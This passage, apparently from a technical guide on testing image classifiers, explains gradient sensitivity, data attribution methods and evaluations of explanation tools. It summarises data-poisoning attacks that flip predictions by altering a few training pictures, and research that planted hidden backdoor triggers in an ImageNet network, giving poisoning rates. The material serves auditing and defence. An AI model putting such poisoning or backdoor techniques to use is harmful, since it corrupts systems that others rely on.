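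Adversarial training changes the classifier, so the new sensitivity map describes the retrained network. That map is clean, but it cannot reliably explain why the network already in use made a mistake.

### Where the link breaks

The derivation assumes that the score changes linearly in every direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that the terms it leaves out may dominate for all but very small perturbations.

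When the score is curved, the gradient can miss fragility completely. Let t be the amount by which a perturbation would change the toy's score, and suppose that another classifier gives the perturbed picture a score of 3 − 2t². At the original picture, t and the gradient are both zero, so the gradient map is blank and the dual norm predicts that small changes have no effect. But the score reaches zero at t = 1.22, which takes a change of only 1.22/39.2 = 0.031 per pixel, or 8 grey levels. This classifier is more fragile than the toy, which needed a change of 20 grey levels.

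The gradient can also make a classifier look more fragile than it is. If the score were 3 + 0.1 sin(100t), the gradient at the original picture would be ten times the toy example's, and the formula would predict a flip at 2 grey levels. But the score would always stay between 2.9 and 3.1, so no change would flip the answer. Gradients of real networks also fluctuate over short distances, which is why SmoothGrad averages them.

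Rounding and other operations that flatten the gradient make both the prediction and a gradient search useless. A dual norm of zero is then a reason to check the method rather than evidence of robustness.

Large perturbation budgets weaken the link even when the gradient is informative. Hummel and colleagues found that the gap between one-step and many-step attacks grew with the budget. The close relation that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 holds for changes of 1.3 grey levels, about a sixth of the usual budget. The sum of absolute gradients also overstates what an attacker can do to a mostly black-and-white picture, such as a handwritten digit, because black pixels cannot get darker and white pixels cannot get lighter.

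A useful check is to compare the predicted distance to the decision boundary with the size of the smallest successful perturbation that a good search finds. If that perturbation is much smaller than predicted, the score approaches the boundary faster than the gradient predicts. If it is much larger, the gradient may overestimate how quickly the score changes over that distance, or the search may be weak.

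### The smallest change to one input

In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance from a project on shared control of self-driving cars (SAFESCAD), Grese and Pasareanu define a network's sensitivity to an input feature as the smallest change to that feature alone that alters the prediction. A smaller change means the network is more sensitive to that feature. Their definition of local robustness is the same except that all features may change together.

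The tester can use a formal verification tool such as Marabou to find the smallest change that alters the classification and prove that no smaller change does, which a saliency map cannot do. An asymmetric version of the test measures increases and decreases separately. It can show, for instance, that a network tolerates a rise in a sensor reading much better than a fall. Each proof covers only a small region around one input. To cover more, Grese and Pasareanu suggest grouping the data into clusters that share a label and verifying a region around the centre of each cluster.

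The definition suits networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as one that predicts whether a driver will react slowly or fast. For pictures, it gives the toy classifier a perfect result, because a single pixel would have to change by 60 to flip the answer, and pixel values only range from 0 to 1. If k pixels may change, each in its worst direction, the required change per pixel is 60/k, which is 0.31 (78 grey levels) for a quarter of the picture and 0.0765 for all of it. A tester of image classifiers should therefore apply the definition to regions of several sizes, since a single-pixel result is almost no evidence of how the classifier handles changes to the whole picture.

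### Perturbations as explanations

A successful perturbation might seem to be a natural explanation of an answer, because it shows what would have had to be different. The trouble is that ordinary perturbations spread over the background. In 2021, Elliott, Law and Russell developed their constrained search into a way of making saliency maps, in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*. The search looks for the altered picture x′ that minimises

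(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ ‖x′ − x‖²

M is how far the original class leads its nearest rival. The target T is negative, so the first term pushes the image across the decision boundary. C_l is the output of layer l, and the second term keeps the inner layers' outputs close to their original values. The third term does the same for the pixels. Elliott and colleagues make a map by squaring the change at each pixel, averaging it over the colours and blurring the result.

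Without the second term, the method would add little to a gradient map. Most networks are piecewise linear, and if the original and altered images lie in the same linear region, the smallest Euclidean perturbation points exactly along the gradient of the score difference.

Elliott and colleagues compared maps made with and without the penalty on the inner layers.

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Plain gradient |
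|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to box the object (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | not reported |
| Average score as important pixels turn grey (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Highest point of the map lies on the object (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 76.3% |

The penalty helped in all three tests. Its result of 0.07 in the test that turns pixels grey was the best of any method compared, but another method, Extremal Perturbation, did better at pointing to the object, with 88.0%. The margins may be slightly overstated, because the team used some of the test pictures to choose which layers to penalise.

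Two of these tests score a map higher when it highlights the object, which is appropriate only if the classifier uses the object. If a network recognises cows by the grass, an accurate map should highlight the grass and would fail both tests. The test with grey pixels more directly tests what the classifier uses, since it measures the classifier's response. Elliott and colleagues also randomized the network's layers one after another. The maps drifted from the objects to other textured areas and then largely disappeared, which shows that they depend on what the network has learned.

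## Tracing the behaviour to the training data

A tester who finds that a diagnosis depends on the ink around a skin lesion has to find out where that dependence came from before anyone can remove it. The tester can audit the training images and their labels for the source, and can use data attribution to estimate how the output would change if the classifier were retrained without certain images.

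### Auditing the training set

A million labels are too many to check by hand, so an audit for wrong labels usually starts by ranking the pictures, and people inspect them from the top. A simple ranking puts the pictures with the highest training loss first, because wrongly labelled examples are hard to fit. Koh and Liang tested another ranking on a collection of emails in which they had flipped 10% of the "spam" labels. They ranked the emails by how much they estimated the loss on each would rise if training had left it out. Inspecting the emails in this order uncovered the flipped labels sooner than inspecting them by loss or at random.

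In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on pictures. They gave random wrong labels to 20% of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, then ranked all 45,000 by their estimated harm to the network's answers on 5,000 other pictures with verified labels. In the best ranking, 83% of the top 4,500 pictures had wrong labels, so checking them would find about 3,700 of the 9,000 errors. Deleting those 4,500 pictures without checking them and retraining the network raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. Real labelling mistakes are probably harder to find, because people tend to mislabel pictures that are ambiguous.

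When a test picture has a near-duplicate in the training set, the classifier can do well on it by memorising the duplicate. To find such pairs, a program retrieves the most similar training pictures for each test picture, and people judge whether any shows the same scene. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) retrieved ten candidates for every CIFAR-10 test picture and showed them to nine annotators. For about 10% of the test pictures, more than half of the annotators agreed that a candidate came from the same scene. If a classifier with 90% test accuracy gets all of those right, its accuracy on the rest is 88.9%. Deleting exact copies does not remove all the overlap. In one collection of satellite pictures, about 20% of the test pictures still showed a location within a quarter of a mile of one in the training set after duplicates had been removed.

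Counting the training pictures can reveal both thinly covered groups and spurious features. For every attribute that might matter, such as the camera, the hospital or the presence of ink, the auditor records how many pictures have it and what share of them carry each label. A group is thinly covered if it has very few pictures. If its share of a label is far from that of the other pictures, the attribute predicts the label and may be spurious.

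Koh and Liang created both faults at once, using tabular hospital records rather than images. Their classifier predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The 20,000 training records included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the classifier then misclassified many children in the test set. A count by age would have revealed the problem. Inspecting the trained model did not reveal it, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

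Images seldom come with such attributes labelled, so an auditor has to think of an attribute first and then label a sample by hand.

### From a pattern in the data to its use

Finding a correlation in the training data does not show that the classifier uses it. If cows and grass always appear together, a network can fit the labels equally well by learning either one. The toy classifier normally uses every pixel, but adversarial training on the same data can set all its weights to zero.

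In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the text of Wikipedia and selected facts with enough support in that text, such as which city is a country's capital. The model had learned about 660 of these facts. They then deleted the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model failed on only 261 of the 660. The filter may have missed some sentences, but most of these facts could be learned without the text that seemed to be their obvious source.

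An audit can also miss patterns the classifier uses, since networks learn from faint patterns that people cannot see, as the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10 showed. A tester therefore needs an experiment to connect a pattern to the classifier's behaviour. The tester can either change the pattern in test pictures and record the outputs, or change the training set.

### Leaving one picture out

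The leave-one-out effect of a training picture z on the output for a picture x is

f(x; θ(D without z)) − f(x; θ(D))

For the toy classifier, this takes only arithmetic. Suppose one pixel's weight of +0.05 comes from five class A pictures in which the pixel is fully on, perhaps because they carry a stamp there. The pixel is off in the other 95 class A pictures and in all of class B. Its average is therefore 5/100 = 0.05 for class A and 0 for class B.

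| Pictures removed from class A | New weight | Contribution to the grey test picture's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/100 = 0.05 | 0.0250 |
| One of the five | 4/99 = 0.0404 | 0.0202 |
| One of the other 95 | 5/99 = 0.0505 | 0.0253 |
| All five | 0/95 = 0 | 0 |

Removing one stamped picture lowers the weight by about a fifth, and removing all five eliminates it. Across all pixels, removing a picture z from class A changes the weights by (m_A − z)/99, where m_A is the mean image of class A. The score therefore changes by x · (m_A − z)/99.

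A tester who adds up the five single effects predicts a drop of 0.048 in the weight, close to the true 0.05. The sum is close because the recipe takes an average. If the recipe took the brightest value in class A instead, removing any one of the five would change nothing, so the sum would predict no change, but removing all five would take the weight from 1 to 0. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, point out that adding up single scores ignores such interactions and counts near-duplicates too heavily. They propose scoring a group as a whole, by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without it.

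Neural network results vary randomly between training runs, so measuring a leave-one-out effect takes many runs. Suppose the lead of the correct class has a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, and one picture changes the average lead by 0.1. Measuring that change with a standard error of 0.05 takes 200 runs with the picture and 200 without it. Doing this for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures would take about ten million runs.

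### The influence function

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Let R(θ) be the average training loss, and let θ be the weights that minimise it, so ∇R(θ) = 0. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new minimum θ_ε satisfies

∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0

For a small ε, the weights barely move, and ∇R(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the weights. Solving for the movement gives

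θ_ε − θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. The loss on a test example then changes by about

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive value means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z was helpful.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training examples constrain the weights. In a direction where the average loss curves steeply, moving the weights would increase the loss on many other examples, so removing one example moves the weights very little. In a flat direction, the other examples barely constrain the weights. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same gradient moves the weights 100 times as far in the flat direction.

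Koh and Liang showed what happens without the inverse Hessian, using a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so any two digits have a positive dot product. Omitting the term therefore made every training 7 appear helpful for classifying a test 7, and every training 1 appear harmful. When they included it, many of the training 7s proved harmful too.

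For the toy classifier, the Hessian is the identity matrix, so its inverse doesn't affect the result. The formula predicts that removing one stamped picture will change the weight by (0.05 − 1)/100 = −0.0095, to 0.0405. The true value is 0.0404. If all five are removed, the formula predicts a weight of 0.0025 instead of 0. The error grows because the formula assumes a slight change in the training set.

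In a network with ten million weights, the Hessian H has 10¹⁴ entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by computing only its products with vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. Repeated products give H⁻¹∇L for the test example, and one dot product per training example then gives the scores for the ranking.

The predictions closely matched the results of retraining for a linear classifier of MNIST digits. For a small neural network, the correlation between the two was 0.86 over the 100 most influential training pictures. This was an easy test because the network had only 2,616 weights and each retraining continued from the trained weights instead of a new random start.

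### Alternatives to the influence function

The formula assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which large networks seldom do. Other methods replace that assumption in different ways.

TracIn estimates how much the training steps on an example z changed the test loss. A step with step size η changes the weights by −η∇L(z), and so changes the test loss by about −η ∇L(z_test) · ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over the training run, in practice at a few saved checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues note that it can distinguish between identical training pictures, to which leave-one-out and influence functions give identical scores. But it measures only what happened at the steps that used z, and a network trained without z might have learned the same thing from other pictures.

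Datamodels treat retraining as a prediction problem. Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and recorded the margin of each on every test picture. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. For each test picture, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin from the list of training pictures present:

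margin ≈ w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over the training pictures i that are present

A penalty on the absolute values of the weights drives most of them to zero. Without this penalty, a formula fitted to 300,000 networks predicted new networks less accurately than a penalised formula fitted to 10,000. The predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on new random halves of the training data. Pooling easy and hard test pictures accounts for part of this correlation, but the relation also held for individual pictures.

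Datamodel weights can reveal groups of pictures that no one has labelled. When the team clustered test pictures by these weights, the pictures in each cluster shared visible features. The team also extracted the main directions in which the weights varied. Retraining without the training pictures most important to one direction lowered accuracy on the test pictures at one end of it, which links these groups to what the networks learn.

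*TRAK* (2023) describes an approximation to datamodels that needs less computation. The method treats a trained network as linear in its weights and compares compressed gradients of the training and test pictures. It requires a differentiable model, and its accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits.

Another approach, called unrolling, applies the chain rule backwards through every training step, which normally means storing every intermediate set of weights. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which needs only a handful of checkpoints because it divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stable within each. SOURCE can handle training that stopped early or happened in stages, such as general photographs followed by medical scans. An influence function would assume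 that the final weights were optimal for both collections.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to the weight given to each training example. It starts from the gradient of the test loss with respect to the model's final parameters and works backwards through the training run. At each step, it records how much each example's weight affected the loss. It reloads or recomputes earlier states as needed instead of holding them all in memory.

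| Method | What a training picture's score estimates | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Change in the output after training again without the picture | At least one training run per training picture |
| Influence function | The same change, if training reached a unique minimum | One set of Hessian products per test picture, one gradient per training picture |
| TracIn | How far steps on the picture lowered the test loss | Gradients at several checkpoints |
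| Datamodels | Average effect of including the picture in a random subset | 300,000 training runs for CIFAR-10, shared by all test pictures |
| TRAK | An approximation to the datamodel weight | Gradients of all training and test pictures, for several networks |
| SOURCE | Average effect of removal over training runs | Gradients and curvature at six checkpoints |
| MAGIC | Effect on one particular network, with the random seed and data order fixed | Three to five times one training run per test picture |

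The fastest method depends on how many predictions need explaining. On one graphics card, MAGIC took about 15 minutes per CIFAR-10 test picture, while training one datamodel network took 17 seconds. At these speeds, training the 300,000 datamodel networks takes about 1,400 hours, as long as running MAGIC on 5,700 test pictures. MAGIC is therefore much faster for explaining a few surprising errors.

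In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the computation MAGIC needs by measuring combinations of test pictures in each backward run. This made the results considerably less accurate on the usual test of attribution.

### Predicting what retraining would do

The usual test asks whether the scores predict the outputs of networks that someone has actually retrained. Its result is the linear datamodeling score.

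1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each leaving out, say, 1% of the pictures.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its loss on the test picture.
3. Predict each loss by adding up the scores of the pictures left out.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses over all the subsets.
5. Repeat for other test pictures and average the results.

A score of 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order, and guessing gives a score of about 0. Since only the order counts, a method can score well even if its predicted changes are far too large or too small.

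Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC scored 0.96 when they removed 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the best earlier methods they tried scored about 0.25. The comparison favours MAGIC because every retraining used the same seed, whereas TRAK estimates an average over seeds. Chen and colleagues measured 0.91 for MAGIC in their own set-up, and 0.78 when they removed 5%. This decline is expected because a derivative describes small changes best. Their own method, which needs less computation, scored 0.34 when it used 50 backward runs for 500 test pictures, and 0.45 when it used 100.

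A good result on random subsets does not guarantee good estimates for single pictures. In *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, Ma and Nyarko (2025) tested their method on a small MNIST network. It scored 0.49 on random subsets, but its correlation with the effects of removing single pictures was only 0.022. These figures matched or beat those of the other methods they compared. Random variation between runs may explain much of the gap, since one picture's effect is so small. Testers should therefore trust a ranking more for groups of pictures than for the exact position of any one picture.

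Random subsets also differ from the groups that testers want to remove, because the pictures in those groups usually have something in common. Ilyas, Park and colleagues tested such groups by choosing between 10 and 1,280 CIFAR-10 training pictures, either by similarity to the test picture or by estimated influence, and retraining without them. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.98.

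### How few training pictures can flip an answer

Attribution also lets a tester search for the smallest change to the training set that flips a prediction. This resembles the search for an adversarial perturbation, except that the tester changes the training data instead of the image.

For 300 random CIFAR-10 test pictures, Ilyas, Park and colleagues removed the 10, 20, 40 or more training pictures with the highest datamodel weights, and retrained a few networks each time. They used the resulting margins to estimate how many removals would make the average network misclassify each picture, then added 20% for safety. For about half of the test pictures, the estimate was 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training pictures (0.5%). The paper's introduction puts this figure at under 200. For a fifth of the test pictures, fewer than 40 removals were enough. Reaching that fifth with the best alternative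 ranking took more than 600 removals per picture.

Retraining confirmed the flip for over 90% of the 300 pictures. Each confirmed number is only an upper limit, like the size of a successful perturbation, because a better search might find a smaller group. Flipping a prediction takes fewer training pictures when they are given a wrong label than when they are removed. For half of the test pictures, 35 well-chosen wrong labels were enough.

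Koh and Liang left the labels alone and changed the training pictures themselves. Their formula can estimate how the test loss responds to each pixel of a training picture:

−∇L(z_test, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇_θ L(z, θ)

Researchers trained a network to tell dogs from fish, and it classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. They then altered training pictures by moving every pixel a small step in the direction that raised the loss on a chosen test picture, retraining, and repeating this up to 100 times. They attacked each test picture separately, starting from a fresh copy of the training set. Altering one of the 1,800 training pictures flipped the answer for 335 of the 591 test pictures, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. In another attack, one altered training picture flipped the answers for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog.

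Two features of the experiment made the attack easier. Koh and Liang retrained only the top layer of a large network, which turns training into fitting a linear classifier. They also made changes too small to survive rounding pixels to whole grey levels, so saving the altered picture in an ordinary 8-bit file would erase them. The attack therefore works only if the attacker can supply unrounded values. An auditor would not see the changes by eye, but the altered pictures moved a long way in the network's last layer of features, and a check there might detect them.

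The most effective pictures to alter were ambiguous or mislabelled. In the attack on the 30 photographs, the altered picture contained both a dog and a fish and was the training picture on which the classifier was least confident. Finding such pictures in an audit therefore also reduces the opportunities for an attack.

### How far to trust the scores

Influence functions have performed poorly in deep networks. Ilyas and Engstrom, citing Basu, Pope and Feizi's *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) and other papers, report that the estimates often correlate only moderately with the results of retraining. Ilyas, Park and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 training images with the highest estimated influence often did not resemble the test image, while those with the highest datamodel weights did.

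Part of the problem comes from damping, a standard repair to the Hessian. If training has not reached a minimum, the Hessian may have directions of zero or negative curvature, and its inverse is then undefined or misleading. Programs therefore add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.01, a curvature of 0.001 becomes 0.011, and the estimated movement of the weights in that direction shrinks by a factor of 11. Damping acts like a penalty for moving away from the current weights, which real retraining does not impose. Sindlinger and colleagues cite *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), by Bae, Ng and colleagues, for the finding that such repairs shift the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect. A low correlation with retraining may therefore mean that the method accurately estimates something other than that effect.

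Randomness in training limits every method. Let f be the output of a newly trained network and f̂ the prediction from its training data. The expected squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can reduce the first term, but the variance comes from the random start and the order of the data, so no analysis of the training pictures can explain it. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore distinguish two questions. Most methods predict how a new network would behave on average after a change in the data. MAGIC estimates how one particular network would have behaved if its data had been different but every random choice had been the same.

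An owner investigating a past error needs to know how the training data affected that particular network, while an owner planning to retrain needs the average effect across training runs. MAGIC requires a record of the random choices made during training and a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, which many ordinary procedures do not. Running a few hundred preliminary training steps often makes the response smooth enough, but MAGIC then cannot measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

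Li and colleagues argue that rankings often disagree because they are based on different questions, and that a complete question must specify the behaviour to explain, the change to the data, and how the network responds to that change. They tested this on clothing pictures with a linear classifier whose training has a single minimum, so they could compute exact answers and rule out approximation as a source of disagreement. Rankings based on the test loss differed significantly from those based on the correct class's score, and rankings for removing a picture differed from those for giving it more weight. Rankings for a single training step were almost unrelated to those for training to a new minimum.

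The choice of behaviour also mattered in the search for wrong labels. When TracIn used the correct class's score, 83% of the top tenth had wrong labels, compared with 54% when it used the loss. The method based on influence functions, however, did better with the loss. To interpret a list of "influential pictures", the reader therefore needs to know which behaviour and which method were used to produce it.

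Even accurate scores do not show which feature of a training picture matters. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with language models by removing the data that taught a known property. They chose four grammatical patterns, such as the agreement in "the boy hurt himself", and deleted every sentence where a filter found the pattern. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept the test sentences that only the full model got right. Then they checked whether the ten training sentences ranked most influential contained the pattern.

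The share of sentences that contained the pattern depended on which pattern was tested. For the largest models, it was as high as 86% for sentences such as "there are few cars", but at most 30% for "himself" and similar words. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both names. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" lacks the pattern but can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". A simple search for matching words found the "himself" sentences every time, so it can work better than attribution if the tester already knows what to look for.

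These results come from fairly small text models, each trained with one random seed, so the percentages are not evidence about images. The caution about interpretation still applies to images. The training pictures ranked highest for a misdiagnosed lesion may contain no ink, and may matter because they share a skin tone, a camera or a lesion shape with the test picture. Even if most of them do contain ink, they may matter for another reason.

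A tester who suspects that the ink affects the diagnoses can also run the same experiment here, by removing the inked pictures from the training set, retraining with several seeds, and comparing the diagnoses with those of networks trained without an equally large random group. The random group should have the same mix of labels, because most of the inked pictures show cancers, and losing so many cancers would change the diagnoses by itself. Painting matching skin over the ink in the training pictures avoids this problem, since the lesions and their labels stay in the training set.

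## The three methods compared on classifiers with known faults

A tester who finds nothing wrong with a classifier cannot tell whether the method missed a fault or the classifier has none. Researchers therefore try the methods on classifiers whose faults they already know. Some of these classifiers are small enough to analyze by hand, and others are full-sized networks in which the researchers planted a fault.

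### Classifiers that look the same to one method

Suppose two classifiers each read a single pixel x and answer "A" when the score is positive. At x = 1, both have a score of 1 and a slope of 1. The straight classifier keeps that slope, so its score reaches zero at x = 0. The bent classifier has the same slope down to x = 0.9 and a slope of 9 below that, so its score reaches zero at x = 0.8. Their gradients at x = 1 are the same, but the distance to the boundary is 1 (255 grey levels) for the straight classifier and 0.2 (51 grey levels) for the bent one. A search that can change x by at most 0.25 flips only the bent classifier's answer.

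Some other sensitivity measures do detect the bend. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 puts the pixel below 0.9 in about 16% of its noisy copies, which raises the bent classifier's average slope to about 2.3. Blanking the pixel lowers the straight classifier's score by 1 and the bent classifier's by 8.2. But blanking would miss a bend that left the score for a black pixel unchanged, as in the single-pixel examples for Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

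An adversarial search can miss a difference between classifiers that their gradients show. Suppose a picture has two pixels, both at 0.8, and two classifiers score it as x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 0.5. Both scores are 0.3, and the smallest change that brings either to zero is 0.3, whether measured per pixel or by Euclidean length. The classifiers are equally fragile, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If pixel 1 lies on a bone and pixel 2 on a hospital's stamp, only the second classifier relies on a spurious feature. The altered picture does not reliably show which pixel a classifier uses, because a search with a random start usually changes both.

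Both classifiers in the third pair are copies of the toy classifier with 784 pixels. In the first copy, one pixel's weight of 0.05 comes from the five stamped class A pictures described earlier. In the second, the weight is the same because that pixel is at 0.05 in all 100 class A pictures. The pixel is off in every class B picture in both copies. The two classifiers give the same score to every possible picture, so no query, gradient or search can distinguish them. Removing one stamped picture from the first copy's training data lowers the weight by about a fifth, but removing any one class A picture from the second's leaves it at 0.05.

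Data attribution can also miss a fault, such as a badly set constant b in the toy, because b does not depend on the training pictures. If the designer had set b lower by 2.9, the grey test picture's score would be 0.1 instead of 3, and a change of one grey level per pixel, rather than 20, would be enough to flip the answer. Removing any training picture would still change the score by the same amount.

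These gaps come from what the tester varies, not from different mathematics. Zhang and colleagues pair each method that explains an output by its input with one that explains it by the training data. Occlusion corresponds to leaving out one training picture, and Shapley values can be computed for pixels or for training examples. Integrated Gradients and TracIn both add up gradients along a path. LIME, which fits a linear formula to the outputs for masked pictures, corresponds to datamodels.

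Methods that share a technique can also share its weaknesses. Occlusion assigned no importance to either eye, and leave-one-out can likewise assign none to either of two duplicate training pictures. Zhang and colleagues add a third kind of attribution, to a network's internal parts, such as single units, and conclude that studying only one of the three kinds is insufficient. They acknowledge an opposing view, that the three fields have benefited from developing separately and will continue to benefit from it.

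### Networks trained to rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

A network may not use a spurious feature planted in the data. *UNMASK* (2026) makes this point about text classifiers. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) counts a feature as part of the correct explanation only if it influences the model's prediction.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, first checked whether each network had the fault. They used X-rays of arthritic knees, photographs of ten dog breeds, and X-rays of hands, which the networks sorted into five age groups. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They then added the same feature to pictures that the network had put in other classes, and counted how many moved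 to the class trained with that feature. They treated a network as faulty if more than 85% moved, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every feature and class.

When a faulty network classifies a tagged picture, the ideal saliency map highlights only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar real maps were to this ideal. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They made the same comparison for clean networks, whose maps should not match the ideal.

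| Tagged pictures | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Clean | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Faulty | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Clean | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Clean | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

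The maps of faulty networks highlighted the tag, but those of clean networks highlighted it nearly as well. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient matched the ideal better for clean networks than for faulty ones. Some of the similarity may come from areas that are dark in both maps. Even so, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. A better test is to add the tag to a picture and see whether the network's answer changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did to sort their networks.

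The maps of faulty networks scored between 0.13 and 0.35 for the blurred background, so the maps failed even when the tester knew what to look for.

To imitate a tester who does not suspect the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of faulty and clean networks on ordinary pictures without it. They conclude that the maps give no warning in this case, but their figures are less clear. On the hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation gave similar maps for the two kinds of network (a similarity score of 0.75), while the other three methods gave maps that differed more (0.35 to 0.39). This difference would be hard to use because a tester normally has one network and no clean copy, and two clean networks with different random seeds might also have different maps.

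Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept activation, a form of sensitivity analysis that measures how a class's score responds to a concept the tester chooses. The tester collects pictures that contain the concept, trains a linear classifier to separate their inner-layer outputs from those of other pictures, and measures how fast the score changes in the direction that separates the two sets. When the team tested directly for the tag or the stripes, the method detected them, without false alarms on clean networks. It performed poorly on the blur. Testing only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, revealed no fault. A program that proposes concepts by cutting pictures into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of cases and was no use for the stripes or the blur.

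The third method ranked training pictures with influence functions. Because these can be inaccurate in deep networks, the team computed them on a linear model trained to imitate each network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. For a test picture with the planted feature, more of the top-ranked training pictures had that feature when the network was faulty. This held for all three features, including the blur. But if every training picture of the class has the feature, a ranking that only favours that class will also put pictures with the feature at the top. The share of top-ranked pictures from the test picture's own class also rose in faulty networks, and a tester could easily take that as a good sign.

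In another experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants heard in advance about possible spurious features.

| Explanation shown | Clean, not warned | Clean, warned | Faulty, not warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
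| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Judging by median ratings, only people who had heard the warning and saw concept scores rejected the faulty network. With SmoothGrad maps, its median rating was one point lower than the clean network's, but not low enough for a rejection. The ranked training pictures made no difference to the median.

The unknown feature can sometimes be found. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for sounds that recurred in the explanations for a class and had people check them. This reliably uncovered planted shortcuts, such as a classifier's use of laughter to recognise applause. They had recordings that contained the shortcut, whereas the ordinary X-rays in the comparison above had no tag to find. It probably also helps that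 laughter is easy to name.

An older tool for images, Spectral Relevance Analysis, groups saliency maps by similarity so that a person can inspect each group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that it works poorly when the features are complex or when very few pictures break the correlation.

### Twelve hidden triggers in an ImageNet network

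Rarer faults are harder to find than the tags and stripes, which appeared in a whole class of training pictures. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet network, each causing a particular wrong answer. Four are patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network label any picture "bullfrog". Four are styles that cover the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four are real objects, such as a fork, which makes the network answer "cicada". Half of the patches and styles work only on one class of picture. For example, a green star makes the network label wallets as orangutans.

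The team planted each patch or style by altering and relabelling 1 in 3,000 training pictures, and each object by relabelling about 1 in 1,500. An auditor who looked at 1,000 random training pictures would have about a 28% chance of seeing the smiley face. After training, the patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test pictures and the objects on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, which an owner with no earlier version to compare would have no reason to notice.

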